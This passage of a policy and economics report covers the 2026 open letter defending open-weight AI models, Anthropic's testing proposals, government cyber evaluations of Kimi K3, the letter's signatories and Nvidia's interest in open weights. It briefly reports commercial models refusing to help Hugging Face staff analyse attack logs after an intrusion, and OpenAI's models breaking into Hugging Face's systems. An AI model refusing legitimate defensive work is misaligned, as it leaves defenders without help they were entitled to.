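- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** This would stop Chinese developers from making up for a shortage of chips by copying American models. Amodei concedes that enforcement is "challenging", since developers often identify the accounts only after substantial copying, according to TNW's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).
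- **Mandatory safety testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, would undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. This addresses the second danger.

Amodei accepts the letter's claims about access and customer control, and its claim about competition "at least for some use cases". He also agrees with its call for targeted measures on distillation. He rejects the idea that openness necessarily helps safeguards or defenders, and wants tests to settle whether it does either.

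The denial is consistent with Anthropic's earlier *Third-party testing*, which called for tests that apply to "everyone developing frontier systems". Such tests are different from a ban on open weights, but a government could forbid the release of a model that fails them, so Amodei's third measure could still prohibit particular open models.

Mishcon de Reya objects that his first danger is not really about safety. It reasons that Anthropic sells to the US government, so Anthropic's argument must be that powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong state's hands. This is fair, though Anthropic has also resisted its own government. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

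### Who would test, and which models

The July statement contains few details, but Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had set out a fuller plan in June. Amodei compares the plan to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His proposal is based on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Within days the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar idea, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

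| | Anthropic's plan | Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer and at least one independent evaluator; a government agency might take over later | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by a company with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Those above certain benchmark scores, which the body would regularly update |
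| After a failure | Fines, a halt to further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use | No deployment in the US market, once the test becomes compulsory |
| Who is exempt | Companies below the computing threshold or below both money thresholds | Developers of models below the benchmark scores |

Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release. He says his plan could cover open and closed models from any country. Anthropic's plan has no separate rules for open-weight models.

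Much of the testing system does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a third plan, from OpenAI, for leaving measurement methods, thresholds and assessors mostly unspecified. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation is still immature and worries that developers will choose lenient evaluators. It suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in the most important cases.

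The level of the computing threshold could determine whether a rule covers Kimi K3. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token of data. K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so its training would reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for such a large model. The threshold in California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices, is ten times higher. K3 almost certainly falls below it, since reaching it would take about 160 trillion tokens. Anthropic endorsed the law but warned that its threshold might not cover some powerful models.

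The money thresholds are a poor fit for open weights because they measure the company rather than what it publishes. A start-up with little revenue and a research budget of $300 million could release a model as capable as GLM-5.3 without any test. The July statement avoids this gap by referring to "all sufficiently capable models", as does Hassabis's plan. Anthropic's June plan allows for a capability threshold "over time". Because nobody can reverse an open-weight release, it would make more sense to start with a capability threshold and use cheap public benchmarks to decide which models need the full test.

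The penalties Anthropic proposes also work better for closed models. Under its June plan, an agency would review developers' reports and outside evaluations, then impose penalties or ask a court to do so. A fine or a halt to the next release does not recover weights that people have already downloaded. Any decision to restrict an open model therefore has to come before publication, as the July statement implies.

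Evaluators would also have to test the version of a model that attackers will have. For an open model, this means removing its trained refusals and perhaps fine-tuning it for the attack. An open and a closed model with identical abilities could then get different results, because the closed model's operator can monitor its customers.

### The test of Kimi K3

The American and British governments did something close to this kind of testing with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They measured how far K3 could get in building exploits for 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. They also gave it access to a simulated company network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

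| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-building score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

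Whether K3 should have passed depends on the standard. K3 would have failed if the standard ruled out any model that can attack a weak network without help. It might have passed if the standard ruled out only models that give attackers much more capability than they already have, because GLM-5.2 was already public and only somewhat worse. The second standard seems fairer to each developer, but it could allow a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last.

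Ten attempts are also too few to measure the risk well. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. Even if K3's true rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of breaking into at least one.

UK AISI planned to run its fuller tests of K3 after the weights were public. Under a compulsory rule, evaluators would have to get the weights before anyone else.

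### A developer in Beijing

Hassabis's plan would influence foreign developers by restricting access to the American market. Frontier models would eventually have to pass tests before anyone could deploy them in the United States, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains. This would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, because K3's licence requires larger American hosts to make a commercial agreement with Moonshot. The plan would not stop Moonshot from publishing an untested model elsewhere, or stop a criminal from downloading that model.

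Amodei's argument against banning Chinese models, that a ban would mainly bind law-abiding businesses, also applies to a test that only controls access to the American market. He acknowledges the problem, writing that testing "would need to be global" and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

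China has its own plans for international rules. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised in July to cooperate with developing regions through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which many see as a rival to American-led efforts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a US-led forum that would use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance. Offering that access gives Washington limited leverage over China, whose companies publish models close to the frontier. Amodei also wants China to cooperate on testing while denying it chips, which makes an agreement harder unless chips become part of the deal.

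If the United States were the only country to test models, Meta and Amazon might have to hold back open models while Moonshot and Zhipu continued to publish theirs. Restrictions would then drive innovation overseas, as the signatories warn. American tests would still matter whenever an American company was about to be the first to publish a model with a dangerous capability, but in the second half of 2026 the most capable open models were mostly Chinese.

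The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions leave models available to everyone else while making them "opaque to us". This is a good argument against a ban that also covers researchers, but a weaker one against a testing rule, which would require evaluators to examine the weights.

### Whom testing would favour

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated approval process, and Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to find it much harder. A testing programme that costs $10 million takes 1% of a $1 billion research budget but 10% of a $100 million one. Exempting smaller developers removes this cost for them, but it does not protect a start-up that builds on a larger company's open model, as Anysphere did with Kimi, if the larger company can no longer publish its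 models.

David Sacks calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains that he means Anthropic is using fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow, and so eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal.

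Anthropic does have a conflict of interest. But Amodei opposes the ban that would help the company most directly, and his proposed rules would bind Anthropic too. Hassabis supports similar tests, although he also works for a company that sells closed models. The best response to the conflict of interest is probably Mishcon de Reya's. The firm thinks an exemption based on capability is the right structure, but does not want AI labs to set the thresholds alone.

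Anthropic has its own reasons to fear a government with this power. Axios reports that in June the White House raised a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, and the company disputed how serious it was before the export order took Fable and Mythos offline. Anthropic's plan offers several ways to limit such decisions, such as requiring an agency to sue before imposing a penalty and allowing it to act only on listed violations. With open weights, a court would need to be able to pause a release immediately, since a ruling after publication would come too late.

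In November, Amodei repeated his call for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### A ban by another name

Even a neutral test could effectively ban the most capable open models. Suppose a closed model becomes dangerously good at hacking and passes the test because its operator monitors customers. Four to seven months later, an open model reaches the same level and fails because nobody can monitor private copies. Unless developers find safeguards that still work after release, every later open model with that ability will fail too, while closed models keep improving.

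Amodei answers that testing should determine whether developers can reduce the risk, and he cites GRAM, the removable-module method, as a promising approach. GRAM may work for biology, but developers can hardly remove hacking skills without making a model less useful to programmers. A strict cyber test could therefore effectively ban frontier open models for software work, even if Anthropic never asks for a ban.

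### Chip controls

Amodei considers chip controls the most efficient way to keep China from overtaking the United States. He relies on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably when trained with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Mishcon de Reya adds that chips are scarce and traceable, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

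Chinese developers have nevertheless come close with much less computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on one software test. Amodei blames smuggling and distillation for part of this. But developers can also find more efficient ways to train, which no export rule prevents.

Critics say that cutting off American chip sales mainly helps China's own chip industry grow, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports. As a hypothetical example, with American sales China might add 100 units of computing power in the first year, and that annual addition might grow by 20% a year. Without them, it might add only 40 units at first, but the annual addition would grow by 60% a year because buyers had to turn to domestic suppliers. The sales controls would then reduce annual supply for about three years and increase it after that. Controls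 on chipmaking equipment are meant to delay that increase by slowing China's factories.

Whether three years is worth having depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Amodei wrote in June that another year or two of scaling would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If so, a temporary lead could matter enormously. Huang, whose company wants to sell chips to China, rejects the idea of a race with an endpoint. If he is right, a stronger Chinese chip industry could outlast any benefit from the controls.

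Tighter chip controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to train their next models, but may also encourage the open releases that Amodei worries about. Webster noted that these companies publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve many users themselves.

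## Who signed, who stayed out and how the list grew

Anthropic was the only large American AI developer to publish its objections to the letter. OpenAI and Google, which also sell mostly closed models, were not among the first signatories but had signed by the end of the first weekend.

### The first 25

The copy hosted by Nvidia gives the original signatories, sorted here by main business:

| Main business | Original signatories |
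|---|---|
| Chips and hardware | Dell Technologies, Nvidia |
| Clouds and model hosts | Hugging Face, Microsoft |
| Open-model developers | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection |
| Software and other companies | Arena, Box, CrowdStrike, IBM, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Non-profits and associations | American Innovators Network, The Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

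Some accounts also put the Canadian developer Cohere in this group, but it joined the next day. The letter is about American leadership, but the 25 include the French company Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs.

The first list left out the companies with the most to lose from open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three biggest absentees and the most likely to benefit from a crackdown. Tom's Hardware observed that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but this is true only of models the companies developed themselves, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models through its cloud. Meta is also a doubtful case, because it did not publish an open version of its Muse Spark model until October.

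### From 25 names to 273

Organisations could sign after publication, so reports from the same weekend give different totals. China's state news agency, Xinhua, counted 32 signatories on the Friday in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 counted 35 early on Saturday, US time, in *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (2026), and noted that three of them, Nous Research, OpenClaw and Prime Intellect, had no logo on the page. Xinhua may therefore have counted logos rather than names, in which case the list had not grown overnight.

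*谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (IT之家, 2026) reported 50 signatories late on the morning of Sunday 26 July in China, when it was still Saturday night in New York. This is consistent with *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026), which put the total at more than 50 by Saturday.

The marketing news site PPC Land wrote that the letter had 77 signatories when it appeared on 24 July, but this must be a mistake, because the original has 25. The article also covers Amodei's statement of 27 July, so the count of 77 probably dates from that day or soon after.

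| Date, US time | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, first version | 25 | Nvidia |
| 24 July, later | 32 | Xinhua |
| 25 July, early morning | 35 | IT之家 |
| 25 July, late evening | 50 | IT之家 |
| About 27 July | 77 | PPC Land |
| 2 August | 235 | Willison |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Microsoft's web page |

Going by the last two figures, at least 36 organisations joined in a single day. That is possible, but Willison first wrote his summary for a sponsors-only newsletter, so his count may be slightly older than its date.

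Microsoft's final copy lists 273 names, including all of the original 25 and 248 that joined later. Microsoft then stopped adding signatories but offered to keep interested companies in mind for "future initiatives".

Publicity probably helped the list grow. Huang's post had more than 11 million views on the first day, according to Constantin, and 63.2 million by the time PPC Land checked. Microsoft displayed the signatories' logos under the letter, so a little-known start-up could appear beside Google and IBM for free.

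The 273 names also represent fewer than 273 independent decisions. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Red Hat to IBM. Y Combinator was an early investor in Coinbase, Docker, DoorDash, Dropbox, GitLab and Replit, all of which signed. The total is good evidence that opposition to restrictions was widespread among technology companies, but little evidence of how strongly each one felt.

### The companies that joined late

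OpenAI signed within hours of the letter's release. Axios reported that it joined over the weekend, but Xinhua had already named it among Friday's signatories. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* says the company signed without fanfare. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) recounts that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman met journalists in New York the day before the letter. Asked repeatedly about a ban on Chinese models, he replied that "having more models is a good thing" and that OpenAI believes in access. Forlini took this as opposition to a ban, but noted that Brockman never quite said so.

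Google was more enthusiastic. It joined on the Saturday, as the list grew from 35 to 50 signatories. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google", according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world needs "a strong and secure open ecosystem" to benefit from AI. Both mentioned Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which Hassabis said people had downloaded more than 300 million times.

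Cohere announced its signature the same day. Co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that users need to control AI because otherwise "it's just another piece of tech oligarchy control". Cohere had already released its most powerful language model, Command A+, as open source.

Elon Musk expressed support before his company SpaceX appeared in any of these reports. He shared a post by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which said that open source empowers people and prevents centralisation, and commented, "Overwhelming support for open source." Benzinga reported this early on 27 July, when it counted 50 signatories. PPC Land includes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, among 77 signatories. Tesla, Musk's other large company, never joined.

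Amazon was the last of the four largest late joiners to sign. It was still absent on 27 July, but Willison included it among the signatories on 2 August. IT之家 had relayed Forbes's explanation for the delay, that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. That cannot have been a decisive obstacle, since Amazon signed within days, and Google, which also owns a large stake in Anthropic, had joined on the first weekend.

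### What the signatories gain

The group counts are approximate, particularly for the smaller start-ups, because many companies on the final list fit more than one group. This report counts Amazon and Microsoft as cloud providers, for example, although both also develop models.

| Main business | First 25 | Final 273 | Examples of later signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hardware | 2 | 12 | AMD, Intel, Cisco, Lenovo |
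| Clouds and model hosts | 2 | 24 | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI |
| Open-model developers | 5 | 16 | Cohere, AI21, Liquid AI |
| Developers of closed frontier models | 0 | 3 | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Software and other companies | 10 | 196 | DoorDash, Pinterest, Spotify, Uber |
| Investors | 3 | 10 | General Catalyst, ARK Invest |
| Non-profits and associations | 3 | 12 | EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation |

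About three quarters of the organisations that joined after the first version were software and other companies. Many of them buy AI, and cheaper models reduce their costs, as Pinterest has reported. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which sells a platform for building software with AI, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". He also had a more specific interest, because Replit had found Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests.

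Some other software companies on the list depend on open weights for their whole business. Ollama and LM Studio help people run models on their own computers, and Unsloth makes fine-tuning software. They would have far fewer customers if the best models were all closed. Security companies on the list, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, can use open models in their products, but they also sell protection against the attacks that those models may make easier.

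Chipmakers benefit when more organisations run models. Open weights have a further appeal for Nvidia's rivals because customers who host an open model, unlike those who rent Claude, can choose to run it on AMD's or Intel's chips. AMD's statement of support stressed interoperability and customer choice.

Among the cloud providers, the specialists Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI have the most at stake. They can host an open model without the developer's permission unless the licence requires it, as Kimi K3's does for larger hosts, but they can offer a closed model only if the developer agrees. Amazon and Microsoft sell both kinds and would lose less if open models were restricted.

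Hugging Face also had a practical reason to sign. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. Those models refused because of the security risk, so Hugging Face used open models it could run itself, Axios reports. This is probably the best example any signatory had of a defender needing open weights, although a closed developer could have fixed the problem by giving security teams a more permissive model.

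Open-model developers would lose their product under a restriction on all open models, but a restriction on Chinese models alone would remove their strongest competitors. Reflection, for instance, might sell more if American companies could not use Kimi. The letter does not mention China, so these developers could sign it without choosing between their principles and that advantage.

Publishing a model can also advertise a company's paid products. Cohere earns most of its money by selling a product called North to businesses, and Frosst has said that open releases help its models reach consumers.

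Developers of closed models had less obvious reasons to sign. Google and OpenAI both publish open models but keep their best ones closed, so they can support open weights without giving away what they mainly sell. Forlini suggests that OpenAI was also worried about the government deciding which models a company may offer. Brockman told journalists that OpenAI had worked "very closely with the government" before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, shortly after the US government had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. If OpenAI signed because it was worried about government control, it was mainly defending its own freedom to release models.

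SpaceX gained a more direct interest in August, when it bought Anysphere for a large sum. Anysphere relied on a Kimi model, so a broad restriction on Chinese models could have disrupted its business.

Investors want their start-ups to spend less on AI, but some also own shares in closed developers. General Catalyst, for example, has invested in both Mistral and Anthropic. Non-profits have the weakest financial interest, though they are not always independent of the companies that also signed. The Linux Foundation collects membership fees from many companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM.

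Axios concluded that how a company makes money helps predict its position, with infrastructure companies favouring open weights and frontier labs more sceptical. That fits the first 25 signatories well but the final list less well, because Google, OpenAI and SpaceX all signed and Anthropic was the only leading American lab that did not. Business interests still seem to explain who signed first and who needed persuading.

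Forlini wrote that she was "not buying" what any of the executives said, since all of them had a business reason to oppose a ban. That is a good reason to check their claims, such as Pinterest's reported savings, but not to reject them. The signatories look forward to AI in factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, but the list includes almost none of the people they describe as beneficiaries. Siemens could represent factories, but the final list includes no universities or hospitals.

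### Who stayed out

McLauchlan described Anthropic as the one major exception among the big AI companies. Among other technology companies, Apple, Oracle, Salesforce, Qualcomm and the chipmaker Cerebras are also missing from the final list.

Only Anthropic's absence was clearly a refusal, since Amodei published his objections three days after the letter. The other absences are hard to interpret. The list was open for only about ten days, and a large company's lawyers may need longer to approve a political statement. Some companies may not have wanted to risk their business with the government, and others may not have cared.

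Companies that did not sign the letter did not necessarily oppose it. The start-up Thinking Machines never signed, but it has published its own open models, and on 27 July it became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that Nvidia set up to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

Surprisingly, two non-profits, Ai2 and the Open Source Initiative, did not sign. Ai2 publishes its training data and code, making it more open than almost any company that signed. The Open Source Initiative argued against restrictions in its own statement. It may have preferred to speak separately, or been reluctant to endorse a letter that calls for much less openness than its definition of open-source AI requires.

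Among the companies in the House investigation of Chinese models, DoorDash signed and was already on the list of 77. Airbnb and Anysphere did not sign, though Anysphere's later owner did. The House committees had been questioning Airbnb and Anysphere since April, which would have been a good reason to avoid attention. The committees wrote to DoorDash on 31 July, a few days after it signed, but the timing does not establish a connection.

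### What a signature commits an organisation to

The signatories make no promises in the letter, whether to publish a model, pay for any of the shared resources they request or stop lobbying for rules that would make open releases harder. Google could keep Gemini closed and Microsoft could decline to host Kimi K3 without contradicting the letter.

Signing is so easy that a signature is weak evidence of what a company wants. Suppose that 90% of companies that firmly oppose restrictions would sign, but so would 60% of companies that hardly care. If the two groups are equally large, a signature raises the chance that a company is a firm opponent only from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but publicity and pressure from business partners would both lead many companies that hardly care to sign.

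The wording is also compatible with very different policies, because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions. Hassabis proposed compulsory tests for frontier models, including open ones, and his company still signed less than two weeks later. On compulsory testing, Google's position may be closer to Anthropic's than to Huang's.

OpenAI's signature on a letter defending open weights raised the most doubts. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models. The next day, Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

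The Axios headline was stronger than the article, which describes warnings about open models and support for more scrutiny, not a request for a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that it had not yet described. The spokesperson added that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for the United States to evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and give defenders the best tools. OpenAI could sign the letter without changing this position. It remained unclear which restrictions the company would consider premature.

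Amodei responded in his statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, more than OpenAI, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company raised but not what it asked for, so Anthropic's records neither confirm nor contradict his claim.

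The two companies differed more visibly in Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and would let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Neither version would ban open weights, but Anthropic supported stricter rules for developers than OpenAI did, which fits their different decisions about the letter.

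A company's signature also doesn't mean that its staff agree with the letter. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letters address different questions, and a person could agree with both. But a government that did what the employees asked might eventually want to limit the release of very capable models, open or closed.

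Publishing a strong model is better evidence of support for open weights than signing a letter, because it costs the developer money and gives competitors something they can use. Three signatories, Meta, Reflection and Amazon, provided that evidence in the autumn by publishing strong open models. Thinking Machines did at least as much without signing, since its Inkling 2 Small outscored Meta's and Reflection's open models on most of the tests that Amazon published.

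## Nvidia's commercial interest in open-weight models

Nvidia publishes models, but it makes its money from the hardware that runs them. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centres. Data centres need chips whether the models they run are open or closed, so open weights help Nvidia only if they lead people to run more AI or change who buys the chips.

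### Models and chips as complements

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If printers get cheaper, more people buy them, and ink sales rise. AI models and chips are complements because running a model requires chips. A company that sells one complement usually gains when the other gets cheaper, and it can sometimes profit by giving the other away.

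Huang applied this reasoning to Kimi K3 in his July interview with Axios, saying that "free AI should be great for hardware", as well as for chips and data centres. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* also says that open models "activate demand across the entire stack", meaning every layer of hardware and software.

On the day of the letter, Bloomberg's Shepard wrote that open weights could spread AI more widely and so increase chip sales. A later Bloomberg article, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026), adds that cheaper models could leave more of the money spent on AI for hardware. Nvidia could gain from that even if total spending fell.

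### Nvidia's sales after DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Investors have twice sold Nvidia shares out of fear that open-weight models would reduce demand for its chips. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that if a Chinese start-up could build a strong model with relatively few chips, other companies would need fewer too. Axios reported that K3 revived that fear in July 2026 and contributed to a sell-off of Nvidia and other chip stocks. Huang said the market had "misunderstood" both events.

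Nvidia's quarters are convenient for comparison because one ended the day before its shares fell over DeepSeek and another ended the day before Moonshot released K3's weights. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the first of those quarters and $68.1 billion in the same quarter a year later. The table also includes the quarters in between and since.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
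|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2025 (DeepSeek fall the next day) | $39.3 billion | – |
| 27 April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 12% |
| 27 July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 6% |
| 26 October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 22% |
| 25 January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 20% |
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 20% |
| 26 July 2026 (K3's weights released the next day) | $96.2 billion | 18% |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 20% |

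Sales nearly tripled in the seven quarters after the DeepSeek fall, so anyone who sold shares because they expected chip purchases to collapse was wrong. The figures are much weaker evidence that DeepSeek increased demand. Growth was slowest in the two quarters immediately after the fall, partly because Washington restricted sales to China in April 2025. Huang's remarks in August 2026 also suggest another cause. He said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", according to Thurrott's *Nvidia Revenues Jump 106 Percent to $96.2 Billion*. He didn't name the lab, but the obvious candidate is OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models. He listed "a thriving open-model ecosystem" among the newer sources of demand.

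It is too early to see an effect from K3 on Nvidia's sales, which grew by 20% in the first quarter after Moonshot released the weights, about as fast as before. Nvidia also can't make chips fast enough to meet demand. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast growth of about 70% for the following fiscal year and described the forecast as constrained by supply. During a shortage, gaining or losing customers mostly changes the length of the queue, so revenue can stay the same.

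### When a price cut sells more chips

Whether Huang or the investors are right depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices and on why the price fell. A common simple model of demand is:

use of AI ∝ price^(−*e*)

The exponent *e*, which economists call the price elasticity, measures how strongly use responds to price. A 10% price cut raises use by just under 8% if *e* is 0.7, and by about 17% if *e* is 1.5.

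Suppose the price of a task falls by 80%, to a fifth of what it was. Use then rises by a factor of 5^*e*. If each task needs *k* times as much computing as before, then:

new chip demand ÷ old chip demand = *k* × 5^*e*

If the price falls because model makers accept lower profit margins, each task still needs as much computing as before, so *k* is 1. If it falls because engineers find a way to do the task with a fifth of the computing, *k* is 0.2.

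| Elasticity *e* | Use of AI | Chip demand after a cut in margins | Chip demand after a gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 0.32 times |
| 0.7 | 3.1 times | 3.1 times | 0.62 times |
| 1.0 | 5 times | 5 times | No change |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 11.2 times | 2.2 times |

A cut in margins raises chip demand if lower prices increase use at all, but a gain in efficiency raises it only if *e* is above 1, so that use grows faster than computing per task shrinks. Economists call this second result the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. The investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were in effect betting that efficiency had improved and that *e* was below 1.

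Real price cuts usually have both causes. At an *e* of 0.7, an 80% price cut still increases chip demand if computing per task falls by less than 68%.

Huang gave no estimate of *e*, which probably varies widely between uses. A cheaper model won't give Airbnb more support cases to summarise, but a programmer with a cheap coding agent can have it try ten solutions instead of one. Lower prices can also persuade a company to use AI for a job it previously left to people, which raises *e* even where the amount of work is fixed.

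K3 is weak evidence for either the panic or Huang's optimism. It cost only about 10% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models need the same computing per task and *e* is 0.7, customers who switched from Sol to K3 would use about 7% more chips. K3 also needs at least 64 accelerators to run, which gives little reason to think chips are becoming unnecessary. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better test because its low price, $0.04 per task, probably reflects both thin margins and much less computing.

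### The money closed developers spend on chips

The calculation so far counts only the chips used to answer customers' requests. Developers also buy or rent chips to train new models, and developers of closed models pay for some of that out of their margins.

Suppose *e* is 0.7 and a closed model costs customers $1 per task, of which 15 cents pays for computing. An open model does the same task with the same amount of computing but costs customers 20 cents. These prices are invented.

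| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 309 |
| Customers' total spending | $100 | $62 |
| Spending on computing to answer requests | $15 | $46 |

Customers spend 38% less in total, but the part of the bill that goes to the chipmaker triples. Bloomberg described this shift towards hardware, which explains how the same change can hurt OpenAI and help Nvidia.

If the closed developer had also been spending 40 cents of each dollar on chips for training, it would have spent $55 on computing for every 100 tasks, compared with $46 after customers switched to the open model. Chip sales would then fall unless somebody else paid for training or *e* was above about 0.81. Investors, governments and large companies such as Meta do pay to train open models, so the fall would probably be smaller than this. But a world with only open models could be worse for Nvidia than one with both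 open and closed models, and Huang has consistently asked for both.

Nvidia also has more to lose from a fall in demand than it used to. By October it had committed to $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $390 billion is more than Nvidia's revenue for the previous four quarters, about $362 billion. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of the orders, but its commitments still give it strong reasons to oppose any policy that might slow the use of AI.

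### A few very large customers

Open weights could also give Nvidia a wider range of buyers. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for 56% of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter, or $60.1 billion. Google, Amazon and several others in this group design their own AI chips.

Nvidia's sales are concentrated among a few customers. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, one direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, and the concentration may continue. Direct customers are often manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so this one isn't necessarily a hyperscaler. In its August filing, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that five direct customers accounted for 70% of its accounts receivable.

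If most people used a handful of closed models, a few operators would buy most AI chips. Each would have the bargaining power to demand lower prices and enough work to justify designing its own chips. A company that hosts an open model such as Kimi K3 for a few thousand customers has to buy or rent what is on the market. Nvidia therefore has a commercial interest in preventing the concentration that it presented as a danger to society in a statement on 27 July, when it warned that blanket restrictions on open models would "risk concentrating power, dependence and vulnerability in a few closed providers".

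Nvidia's customer base is already broadening. Kress said in August that about half of the data-centre business came from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Sales to these customers reached $47.5 billion in the October quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while sales to hyperscalers grew by roughly 70%. The group includes specialist AI clouds that may also serve closed models, so its growth doesn't measure the effect of open weights.

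### Nemotron and Hugging Face

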